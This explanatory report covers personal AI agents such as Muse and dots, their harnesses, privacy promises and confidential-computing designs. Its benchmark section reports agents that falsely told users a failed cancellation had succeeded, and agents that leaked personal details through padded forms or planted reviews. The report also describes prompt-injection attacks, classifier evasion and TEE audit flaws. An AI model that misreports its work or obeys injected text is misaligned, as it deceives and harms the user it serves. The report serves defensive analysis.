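# Personal AI assistants under user control: privacy, authority, loyalty and incentives

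## What is a delegated personal assistant, and what would "user control" mean?

A delegated personal assistant is an AI agent that holds a person's accounts, memory and some of their money, and works on their tasks while they are away or asleep. The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, applies it to systems that use outside tools to pursue a goal for someone. Meta released one such assistant, Muse, in September 2026, and OpenAI released its "dots" three weeks later. The provider is the company that operates the assistant or the model behind it.

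### How the assistant works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open an inbox or pay a bill. Separate software, called the harness, gives the model tools, memory and a schedule, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

Suppose the user asks why the phone bill went up. The harness puts together a prompt that contains the question, the user's standing instructions, any stored memories that look relevant and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as searching the inbox for messages from the phone company. The harness runs the search through a connector, which is a link that lets the assistant read or change data in another service, and adds the results to the next prompt. The model then requests another tool, and so on until it returns a final report or a question for the user. If no connector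 can do the job, the assistant can use a browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that runs remotely, fills in fields on public websites and pauses when it needs information or confirmation. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement because every action passes through it. A spending limit in the harness applies no matter what text the model produces. The model's input has no comparable barrier. The user's instructions and a stranger's email arrive in the same stream of text, and the model has to tell them apart.

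The harness saves facts and preferences from a task to memory, so later conversations start "from shared context rather than from scratch", as OpenAI's *Dreaming* puts it. It can also save mistakes, and the assistant can then keep acting on a false entry long after the source of the error has disappeared.

The harness can also start the cycle with nobody present. OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* describes starting it at a chosen time or in response to an event in a connected app, such as an incoming message. If a message is the trigger, its sender determines when the assistant starts work. Since the user's phone and laptop may be off, the assistant usually runs in the provider's cloud on a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer isolated from others on the same hardware. This isolation protects customers from one another, but the company that runs the hardware can ordinarily still access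 what is inside the VM.

A chatbot, by contrast, only answers, and a wrong answer does no damage until someone acts on it. The assistants of 2025 could act, though mostly during a session that the user had opened. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, with examples such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025). Users took over its browser to type in passwords and had to supervise it on certain sites. One exception was that they could make a finished task repeat daily, weekly or monthly, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the now withdrawn product. Still, Isa Fulford, one of its developers, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that "every agent task is initiated by the user" and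 that future agents should do things unasked. Dots now do this. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot catches an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal.

### An overnight example

Before going to bed at 11 pm, a user gives the assistant three jobs to finish by morning: lower the phone bill, move Thursday's medical appointment to the following week, and buy a replacement dishwasher pump for under $80. Even these ordinary errands require a good deal of access.

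| Task | What the assistant reads | What it holds | What it sends | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the phone bill | Past bills, the contract, data usage, rival offers | Login for the phone account; the highest price the user would accept | Account number, answers to identity checks, a request for a lower rate | The phone company |
| Move the appointment | The clinic's confirmation email, the user's calendar | Login for the clinic's booking page | Name, date of birth, times that suit | The clinic and the company that runs its booking system |
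| Buy the pump | The dishwasher's model number, old orders, product pages and reviews | A means of payment, the $80 limit, the home address | Name, address, payment details | The shop, the payment company and the delivery firm |

In an ordinary cloud design, the provider's machines process every item in the table in readable form, so the last column leaves the provider out. The email and calendar companies already store part of this material. No counterparty (a person, company or other agent that the assistant deals with on the user's behalf) needs more than the information in its own row, and some items should reach no counterparty. For example, if the phone company learns the highest price the user would accept, it has little reason to offer a lower one. Payment details are easier to protect. Muse can pay with a one-time card number that hides the real card from the shop, according to Meta's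 *Introducing Muse* (2026).

The instructions also leave gaps. Suppose the best pump at 3 am costs $74 plus $9 for delivery. The user is asleep and never specified whether the limit included delivery. The three jobs also differ in how easily the user could undo a mistake. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an earlier browsing agent, sorted tasks by how severe the possible harm was and how easily it could be reversed, and gave buying the wrong shoes as an example of an inconvenience. Buying the wrong pump is similar, since the user can probably return it. But if the assistant gives up a medical slot, another patient may have taken it by morning, and a cheaper phone plan may commit the user to a two-year contract.

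### Where harm could come from

The provider sees the most user data. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Meta's Muse has access to far more than Facebook or Instagram can see, because it needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps to do its work. The campaign group Privacy International warned in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that such tools would generate new datasets about their users and store them beyond the users' reach. A provider could use that material to target advertising, train models or steer the user's purchases towards its partners. Governments are a separate danger because they can legally demand whatever the provider is able to read, and Privacy International expects them to seek access to these datasets.

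Outsiders, who are attackers other than the user or the provider, mainly use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the assistant reads to make it follow their instructions. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Outsiders can also gradually corrupt the assistant's memory, or compromise one of its tools.

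Counterparties have their own interests and design the pages on which the assistant acts, so they can obtain personal data through an ordinary web form, without any attack. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using a scripted shopping and booking platform and a scripted user. Each agent received a request, standing instructions, a memory log and a profile of 12 personal details, then chose among six options and filled in a form. Liu ran every situation in a plain version and in versions that changed one thing. When the form gained two "recommended" fields that the service did not need, the share of runs in which the agent sent an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%. Planted reviews that asked AI assistants for personal details obtained them in 41% of attempts, against 0.7% without such reviews. These figures are not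 estimates for Muse or dots, since Liu tested no proprietary models and ran the open ones with little or no extended reasoning.

The model can also make mistakes of its own. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that assistants might be manipulated or "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". A false report can do as much harm as a wrong action. In Liu's cancellation tests, where the platform put obstacles in the way, agents failed to cancel 440 times and told the user in 184 of those cases that they had succeeded. A user who gets such a message has little reason to check the phone bill for further charges.

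Finally, the user may be the one doing harm. An assistant that can search, write messages and run all night could help a stalker follow a former partner or a fraudster approach victims. Less seriously, a user who connects an inbox also exposes what friends, relatives and colleagues have written, even though they never agreed to deal with the assistant.

### What user control would require

One reading of user control is that the assistant asks before it does anything important. Providers rely on this idea; OpenAI's *Introducing dots* tells users they are always in control in a heading above its entries on permissions and approvals. When OpenAI made the same claim for its 2025 agent, Privacy International objected that the company ultimately left users to weigh the trade-offs themselves. Approval prompts, which ask the user to confirm an action before the assistant takes it, also take up the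 user's attention. Liu wrote two simple rule-based agents that handled every booking correctly. One asked only the questions the situation required, while the other asked before every step, which came to 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. With either approach, a question asked at 3 am goes unanswered until the user wakes up.

For an absent user, control has to mean that the limits set in the evening still hold during the night, whoever pushes against them, and that the user can check the result and change course in the morning. This breaks down into seven guarantees:

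1. Confidentiality from the provider: the company that runs the assistant cannot read the user's data or watch what the assistant does with it. It therefore has nothing readable to give to a government.
2. Resistance to outsiders: text planted in an email, web page or review cannot make the assistant leak data, spend money or take an action the user did not ask for.
3. Limited authority with a record: the assistant can use only the accounts, sums and actions that the user has granted, the user can withdraw the grant at any time, and a log that the assistant cannot alter shows what it did.
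4. Restraint in disclosure: each counterparty receives only what its part of the task requires. The clinic learns which times suit the user and nothing else from the calendar.
5. Protection of other people: the user cannot turn the assistant against others, and the assistant handles what it learns about third parties with care.
6. Loyalty: the assistant puts the user's interests ahead of those of the provider, advertisers and counterparties, and reports truthfully. Human agents often owe a similar legal duty to the people they act for.
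7. Freedom to leave: the user can move memory, settings and records to another provider and have the old copies deleted.

An assistant can meet one of these and fail another. It might buy the right pump but give the shop the user's Social Security number, or keep the user's information private but buy a sponsored pump at a higher price. Liu counted a booking as successful only if the assistant placed the right order, disclosed nothing needlessly, got consent where the user had asked for it, kept the charge within its authority and reported accurately. The best of the 17 models did all of this in 82% of cases and the worst in 2%.

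Some of the guarantees also conflict with each other. If the provider cannot see what the assistant is doing, it cannot notice that a user is harassing someone. Tight limits on authority also make the assistant less useful, since an assistant that may not accept any new contract cannot finish lowering the phone bill.

### Policy promises and technical guarantees

One way a provider can support a claim about its assistant is with a policy promise, which it could technically break. For its 2025 agent, OpenAI allowed a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to access users' content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. OpenAI logged this access and trained its staff, but the data remained readable and OpenAI decided who could read it.

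A technical guarantee is a limit that holds, under stated assumptions, even if the provider or the model tries to cross it. In its launch announcement for Muse, Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems, which is a policy promise. It also announces a later version that would encrypt the whole VM with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". If that design works as described, it is a technical guarantee.

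The same distinction applies to limits on the assistant itself. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls, such as a network rule that blocks all traffic to unapproved addresses, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. A classifier reduces the number of successful attacks, but an attacker who keeps trying may find a message that gets through. The network rule blocks an unapproved address however persuasive the message is, as long as the rule covers every route out and the software enforcing it has no flaws.

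Confidentiality from the provider is harder to enforce, because the model has to process the data somewhere. One approach is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep data unreadable even to whoever runs the machine. Before sending anything, the user's device can check a remote attestation, which is evidence signed by the hardware that identifies the software running in the TEE. The user then relies on the chip maker and the code, and much less on the provider's good behaviour.

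Policy promises still have value because a court or regulator may punish a company that breaks one, and for some of the seven guarantees little else is available. For example, no chip can certify that the pump the assistant chose was the best one for the user. Technical guarantees also need outside checking, because attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. In *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta committed to publish components of an earlier private processing system and a detailed security design paper, and to pay researchers who found flaws in the system.

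## What do the assistants on sale today promise, and who enforces each promise?

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI released dots on September 29. Both companies have put technical barriers around their assistants. Most of these barriers protect the user from outsiders and from the assistant's mistakes. The user relies mainly on policy promises for protection from the provider.

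### Prices and availability

Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. It allows 100 million tokens a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A token is about four characters of text, so a person who only chatted would struggle to use them all. An assistant uses tokens much faster because the harness sends the model a new prompt at every step of a task.

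OpenAI first limited dots to adults on the Business Premium plan and on Pro, whose tiers run from $100 to $500 a month (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait, and large organisations on the Enterprise plan got a beta version that was off by default. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers to the $20 Plus plan worldwide, brought them to the European countries it had left out, and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. ChatGPT's free users still do not get one.

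Other companies sell similar products. IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, names Google's Gemini Spark and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and notes that Apple has added agent features to iMessage.

### Inside Muse

Meta gives each Muse user a separate VM. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes it as an isolated Linux computer that can compile code, run several sub-agents at once and start scheduled jobs. The user's phone or browser connects directly to this machine. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reported that one such VM had two virtual processors, about 8 GB of memory and 100 GB of storage, close to a basic laptop. Those are one observer's readings, and Meta does not guarantee them to every user. They also describe only the workspace, not the power of the model.

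Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes that the team designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. The VM therefore has two parts.

The first part is the runtime cell, which holds the harness, the user's working files and the tools that Muse runs. The cell is a container, a walled-off section of an operating system with its own file system. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta has also removed the permissions that a program in the cell would need to inspect other programs or reconfigure the network. If Muse opens a page about dishwasher pumps that contains planted instructions, the text arrives in the cell, and any damage should stay there.

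The second part is the rest of the VM, where Meta keeps the more sensitive data and the security services. One of these services uses models and classifiers separate from the main model to check its inputs and outputs for prompt injection and dangerous uses. This is a probabilistic control in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, so some attacks will get past it.

Another service stores credentials. Meta says that any password a user shares, including one typed into Muse's browser, goes into secure storage, and that Muse can use the password without seeing it. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, Muse works with surrogate tokens in place of the real details, which are held in encrypted vaults. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore cannot copy the phone company password and log in from elsewhere. But the attacker may still be able to misuse the account through Muse, which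 has permission to use it.

The Sentinel is supposed to prevent that. It runs separately from Muse on the same VM, and Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. When Muse proposes an action, such as emailing the clinic, the Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers it, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and Axios reported that a permission can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. A user could open the clinic's booking page to Muse for one night, for example. Meta executives told Axios that they had tried to limit the prompts because people who have to approve every small step start approving without reading.

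The Sentinel's strength as a barrier depends on how much it relies on fixed rules. Meta calls it an agent, which suggests that a model makes at least some of the decisions, and a clever message might mislead that model too.

Meta built the first connectors with the companies whose services they cover, including email, and also built connectors for its own Instagram and Facebook. It wrote detailed instructions for Muse on using each one. Muse can also write its own connector for any service with a programming interface, and it can use the browser for the rest. The Sentinel therefore has to deal with services that Meta's engineers never examined.

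Meta has already had to repair the barriers between Muse customers. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal Meta databases.

### What leaves the Muse VM

Sheasha calls the VM the "system of record" for everything the user puts into Muse, but adds that the VM sends out "limited data" when necessary for inference (running the model to get its next output) and telemetry (automatic reports on how the software is working).

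Inference is the larger concern. XenoSpectrum explained that Meta does some of the AI processing outside the user's own VM, and that the model and even the browser may run on infrastructure that Meta provides to everyone. For the phone bill, the prompts would include the relevant emails and the contract. Even if each prompt contains only what the task needs, over several months the prompts could cover a large part of the user's inbox, calendar and spending.

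Axios reports that Meta may use what people send to its models unless users turn this off. Meta's own announcement says users have the right to opt out of having their interactions used for training.

Meta promises to keep both Muse conversations and the data in the VM out of its ad systems. Muse carried no advertising at launch, although Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Even if Meta keeps its promise, the promise does not bind other companies. A shop that sells the user a dishwasher pump, for instance, may pass details of the purchase to advertisers.

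### Inside dots

Dots are set up in much the same way. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each one works from a separate computer and browser in the cloud, and that plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the computer as a protected workspace.

Users set what a dot may do on its own and can add preferences through a feature called Custom Rules. A separate check runs before the dot acts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy on its own but gets the user's approval before starting a refund request.

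Custom Rules raise the same question as the Sentinel. Suppose the user writes, "Don't agree to anything that ties me in." Software that only compares words would probably miss that this rules out a two-year phone contract, so a model has to interpret the rule, and models sometimes make mistakes. A rule such as "never send email" leaves much less room for error, because the harness can withhold the tool for sending email. Users who want a firm limit are better off with a setting that removes access than with a written rule.

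Besides signing in to websites through a password manager, dots can make purchases. A later entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which gives the shop a substitute card number and hides the real one from both the shop and the agent. OpenAI is releasing it gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States who have an eligible US card. It warns that approving a purchase does not confirm the order, and tells users to check for the shop's confirmation. In the overnight example, a user who approves the pump at 11 pm could still have no order in the morning.

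In late October OpenAI began letting US Pro subscribers exchange text messages with their dots. A dot can text only with its own user, and neither it nor OpenAI gains access to the user's other conversations. Linq, an outside messaging company, carries the messages, so one more firm handles them. OpenAI says it tested the arrangement extensively for security weaknesses, using its own models and outside specialists.

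### Memory and training in ChatGPT

A dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Dots are part of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on sources including past chats, saved files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Because of the connected apps, memory may hold facts the user never typed, including facts about the people who write to them.

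Users can review, change and remove what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* adds that they can delete conversations and decide whether the company may train on their data. Meta similarly lets users tell Muse to forget particular things. In both cases users have to trust the provider to delete the data, since nobody outside the company can see whether a copy remains.

Some privacy features protect chats only from other people. Since October, ChatGPT users have been able to lock chosen chats behind a PIN. The lock keeps out someone who picks up the user's phone, but it doesn't change retention or training settings, according to OpenAI's release notes.

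### Who could break each promise

Meta's policies forbid the company from looking inside a user's VM, but it could still do so. David Singleton, vice president of engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged this to *Wired*, SiliconANGLE reported. The table below separates promises that depend on company policy from those that depend on technology.

| Promise | Product | What enforces it | Who or what could break it |
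|---|---|---|---|
| Meta does not look inside the VM | Muse | Policy | Meta, or a government that orders it to look |
| Conversations and VM data stay out of Meta's ad systems | Muse | Policy | Meta |
| The provider does not train on the data of users who refuse | Both | Policy | The provider |
| The provider deletes what the user deletes | Both | Policy | The provider |
| Other users' agents cannot reach the VM | Muse | Technology: isolation between VMs | An outsider who finds a flaw; Meta |
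| The agent cannot see passwords | Muse | Technology: credential storage outside the runtime cell | An outsider who breaks out of the cell; Meta |
| The agent and the shop cannot see the real card number | Both | Technology: substitute card details | The company that holds the real card details, or a thief who gets into its systems |
| Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval | Muse | Technology: the Sentinel | An outsider who tricks or bypasses it; Meta |
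| Sensitive actions wait for the user | Both | Technology: the Sentinel in Muse, a separate check in dots | A check that misjudges the action; a user who approves without reading; the provider |
| The user can see everything the agent has done | Muse | Technology, plus Meta's word that the record is complete | Meta; a fault in the logging |
| A dot exchanges texts only with its user | Dots | Technology: the messaging software | OpenAI or Linq; someone who has the user's phone |
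| Meta cannot read the VM | Muse Confidential VM, announced for late 2026 | Technology: encryption with a key that only the user holds | A flaw in the hardware or software |

Meta could break nearly every Muse promise in the table, including most of the technical ones. The runtime cell and the Sentinel limit what the agent can do, but Meta writes the software for both and can change it. Sheasha notes that the published description covers the system at launch and that Meta will make changes as threats develop. Without remote attestation, a user cannot check whether the running version still matches the description. This report therefore counts these barriers as technical guarantees against the agent and outsiders, but as policy promises about Meta's own conduct. The same applies to OpenAI, which runs the dots' computers and the check on their actions.

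Outsiders can also check some promises more easily than others. Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against one user. A researcher with a Muse account can attack the cell or the Sentinel and show the result. But the researcher can't find out whether an employee opened someone's VM, or whether a training run included conversations from users who had opted out.

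That leaves regulators, courts and Meta's concern for its reputation to enforce its promises about Muse. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company a record $5 billion for privacy violations, according to IT168, and it emerged the same year that Meta had stored millions of users' passwords without encryption. Fines that large give Meta a strong reason to keep its promises. But they come years after the violation, and only if somebody discovers it, and they do not make the exposed data private again.

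### Has Muse Confidential VM shipped?

Meta announced Muse Confidential VM at the September launch and promised it for "later this year". Axios also reported that Meta aimed to release it by the end of 2026. There was no public sign of a release by early October, and its status since then is unconfirmed. Singleton's admission therefore remains the best guide to the Muse that people use now.

In the planned version, according to SiliconANGLE, each VM would run in a TEE and users would manage the keys on their own devices. This would turn the first row of the table from a policy promise into a technical guarantee, at least for data that stays in the VM. But if prompts still go to a model on Meta's ordinary servers, Meta could read them there even if the VM is encrypted, so the model would need the same kind of protection.

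## Where can the assistant run so that its provider cannot read the user's data?

The assistant can run in the cloud inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the provider's own staff cannot read the user's data. It can also run entirely on a computer the user owns. A mixed design keeps the memory and logins on that computer and sends individual questions to a large model running in a TEE in the cloud.

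*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called in August 2026 for a mode in which no company running a personal agent, including Meta, could look at the user's information or let anyone else look.

### One request through a sealed machine

Meta already runs a sealed system in WhatsApp to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the servers use AMD processors that encrypt the memory of each protected VM with a separate key. The processor generates the key and never shares it with the software that manages the server, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which do the model's heavy calculation, have a similar protected mode.

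Suppose a user asks for a summary of 50 unread messages:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real copy of WhatsApp without naming the user. It then connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
2. Meta's system picks a TEE without knowing who the user is. The phone sends that TEE a random number.
3. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys for the connection. The private key stays inside. The processor signs a report that covers the matching public key, the random number and the software the TEE is running.
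4. The phone checks the report. The signature must trace back to AMD, the random number must match, the processor's firmware must be recent enough, and the software must appear in a public log. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the messages so that only this TEE can decrypt them. A program inside passes them to the model, which runs in a TEE of its own, over a connection that it checks in the same way.
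6. The model writes the summary, and the TEE encrypts it and returns it to the phone. The TEE has no lasting storage, so it keeps no copy.

The arrangement depends on the fourth step, which the phone carries out using an app that Meta wrote. Meta could release a version of WhatsApp that skips the check. But researchers can reverse-engineer the app, so Meta would run a real risk of getting caught.

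### What the provider has to measure and publish

The processor measures software by calculating a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. AMD's processor fingerprints the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. That software then checks the fingerprint of the next layer, and so on up to the application. If anything outside this chain can influence how the program behaves, the phone may approve a machine that exposes the user's data.

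Fingerprints are useful only if the phone can check them against a list of accepted ones. If Meta alone kept the list, it could secretly add a version that spies and use it on one person. Meta therefore submits each fingerprint to a log that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains. Entries can be added to the log but not deleted. They also expire (after a few weeks for the basic operating system image), which stops Meta from going back to an old version with a known flaw.

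Someone then has to examine the software that the fingerprints identify. Meta promises to release the programs to eligible researchers, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days if they contain security fixes that other companies have not yet announced. Source code is easier to read than compiled programs, but it is weak evidence of what the compiled program does unless researchers can compile it themselves and get exactly the same file, which engineers call a reproducible build. Meta did not yet have reproducible builds when auditors last checked in 2025.

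Meta also keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) private and logs only their fingerprints. This matters little for message summaries, but a shopping assistant's private system prompt could favour certain shops, and attestation would not reveal it.

### The audit of WhatsApp's system

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review during February 2025, with full access to the source code and working servers (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*). They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the machines. They found 28 problems and rated eight of them high severity.

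Some of the worst flaws involved data that no measurement covered. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that the TEE loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the TEE's measurement. An insider could have added a line to the file that made the system load extra code and copy every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The auditors found the same weakness in the tables that list attached hardware for the operating system. A false entry could have described a fake device with permission to read the protected memory. Meta now restricts what the settings file may contain and checks the hardware tables at start-up.

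The checks themselves also had flaws. The phone accepted whatever patch level the firmware reported, so an attacker with control of old, vulnerable firmware could pass it off as new. The phone now compares the report with a certificate signed by AMD. The report also did not include a random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and collected messages indefinitely. Meta added the random number in response. The auditors also found that the servers running the model did not verify the attestation of their Nvidia GPUs, and that insiders could have used weaknesses in the anonymous routing to single out users. Meta fixed these too.

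Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed, all eight of low or informational severity. Two of the partly fixed problems are of high severity. One is the lack of reproducible builds, and the other is that a phone cannot tell whether the AMD processor that signed a report is in a Meta data centre. Meta now lists its approved processors in the public log, but Hess and colleagues note that outsiders cannot confirm that the listed chips are intact.

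The auditors found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or keep it afterwards. They did not attempt physical attacks or examine the firmware from AMD and Nvidia. NCC Group (2025), another security company, spent 115 person-days on a separate review in the first half of that year.

Trail of Bits blames the flaws on how Meta built and deployed the system. It still thinks TEEs can work for private AI, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Meta's specialists designed this system to keep Meta from reading users' data, yet it had eight serious vulnerabilities a few months before launch. This is a reason to be wary of a sealed assistant whose provider has not published a similar audit.

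### Attacks on the hardware

The companies that make TEEs do not promise to protect against an attacker who can open the server. The memory chips sit outside the processor, and an attacker with the right equipment can tamper with the connection between them or disturb the processor to cause errors they can exploit. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's TEEs. An attack does the most damage when it steals the key that a processor uses to sign attestation reports, because the thief can then sign a convincing report for a machine with no protection.

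Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory or the data it exchanges with other H100s. The unencrypted links matter for assistants because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. Meta considers interception difficult because the parts are tightly packaged, the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment for the job. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

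France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. The agency advises anyone worried about such an attack to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. It adds that trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer no defence against someone powerful enough to coerce the chip maker.

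ANSSI's advice suits a ministry better than it suits most people. An ordinary cloud provider can search millions of accounts remotely, while someone physically attacking a TEE has to work on individual servers. WhatsApp's anonymous routing makes the attack harder still, because Meta cannot direct a chosen person's requests to a server it has tampered with. For most users, a TEE therefore removes the forms of surveillance that are easy to carry out and hard to detect. A journalist or dissident targeted by a government has more reason to follow ANSSI's advice.

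### Sealed systems from Apple, Confer and Anthropic

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the model on the user's device. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* points out that the user's device, not Apple, decides whether a server is acceptable. Apple publishes every version of the server software in a public log. Because Apple also designs the phone, the server chips and the operating system, there are fewer gaps between suppliers, but the user has to trust one company for nearly everything. Meta's system spreads that trust across AMD, Nvidia, Cloudflare and the company that runs the relay.

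Confer is a private chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. The user holds the private key, the model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and outsiders can check that the servers run the published software. Marlinspike is also working with Meta on Muse Confidential VM, according to WIRED.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a research design that Anthropic developed with the security company Pattern Labs. Most of the software that runs Claude in this design never handles readable data. A small program called the loader decrypts each prompt, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the answer. Engineers can change everything around the loader without weakening the protection, and auditors have much less code to examine. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only to a machine that has proved it is running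 the approved loader.

The full report describes two ways to include the AI chip. Anthropic could use a chip with its own protected mode or connect an ordinary one to a protected processor. The company was exploring the design for chips that do not fully support confidential computing, and said it would rely on its cloud suppliers for physical security in the meantime. The key server makes the final decision about which machines to trust. If Anthropic runs it, users still depend on Anthropic, so the company is also considering independently controlled key servers. Anthropic called the work an early sketch and did not commit to a product.

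Businesses can already buy something similar. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service meant to stop the cloud company, the model's developer and Cohere itself from reading prompts. Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team working on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such systems can still include strong misuse checks.

### Why an assistant is harder to seal than a chat

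WhatsApp's system doesn't keep the conversation after answering a question, so the phone sends it again with each follow-up. But a personal assistant has to work while the phone is off, so its memory, files and logins have to stay in the cloud.

The provider can encrypt those files, but something has to unlock them whenever the VM restarts. XenoSpectrum notes that a Muse user's files persist even though the same VM does not run all the time. If the only key is on the user's phone and the phone is off, a restart during the night leaves the files locked, and the assistant cannot continue its work that night. The alternative is a key server like Anthropic's, but that server also needs to be sealed, and the user has to trust another operator.

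The software also keeps changing. Muse compiles code and writes its own connectors, as Sheasha describes, and a fingerprint taken at start-up cannot cover a program that the agent writes later. Ordinary operating systems that users can modify present the same problem. *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (2026), a talk at the All Systems Go! conference, calls many attempts to protect them this way "security theater". A more promising approach is to measure the parts that should never change, such as the credential store and the Sentinel, and to treat everything the agent installs as hostile. Muse's separate runtime cell would suit that approach.

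Maintenance is another way the user's data could reach the provider. WhatsApp's TEEs release only the error messages and statistics that Meta has approved in advance. An assistant that runs all kinds of programs will fail in many more ways, and its engineers will want to see what went wrong.

An assistant has to share some data with others to do tasks such as moving a medical appointment. Meta says prompt injection cannot leak data from WhatsApp's system because its features share nothing with anyone else, but that protection would not apply to such an assistant. Even WhatsApp's optional web search exposes some data, because the TEE sends the search terms in plain text through Meta's servers to a search engine. Meta removes the user's identity and limits each search to 100 characters, with at most five searches per request.

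Limits like these would not help with the clinic's booking form, which needs a name and date of birth. If the assistant's browser runs inside the TEE, it can encrypt the form all the way to the clinic, and the provider learns only which site the assistant visited and when. But Muse's browser may run on shared infrastructure outside the user's VM, in which case Meta could read the form even if it had sealed the VM perfectly.

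Finally, the assistant cannot be anonymous to its provider in the way a WhatsApp summary request is. Any server can handle such a request, but an assistant's VM belongs to one customer, and the provider decides which server it runs on. The provider could attack a particular person by putting that person's VM on a machine it had tampered with. ANSSI's warning about targeted attacks therefore applies more strongly to a sealed assistant than to WhatsApp's summaries.

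### Running the assistant at home

A user can avoid these problems by keeping everything on a computer at home. OpenClaw is a popular open-source harness that people install on their own machines and contact through ordinary messaging apps. Installing it does not guarantee that the data stays at home, because OpenClaw can use a model that runs somewhere else. The sample OpenClaw settings in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), for instance, send every prompt to a server rented from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

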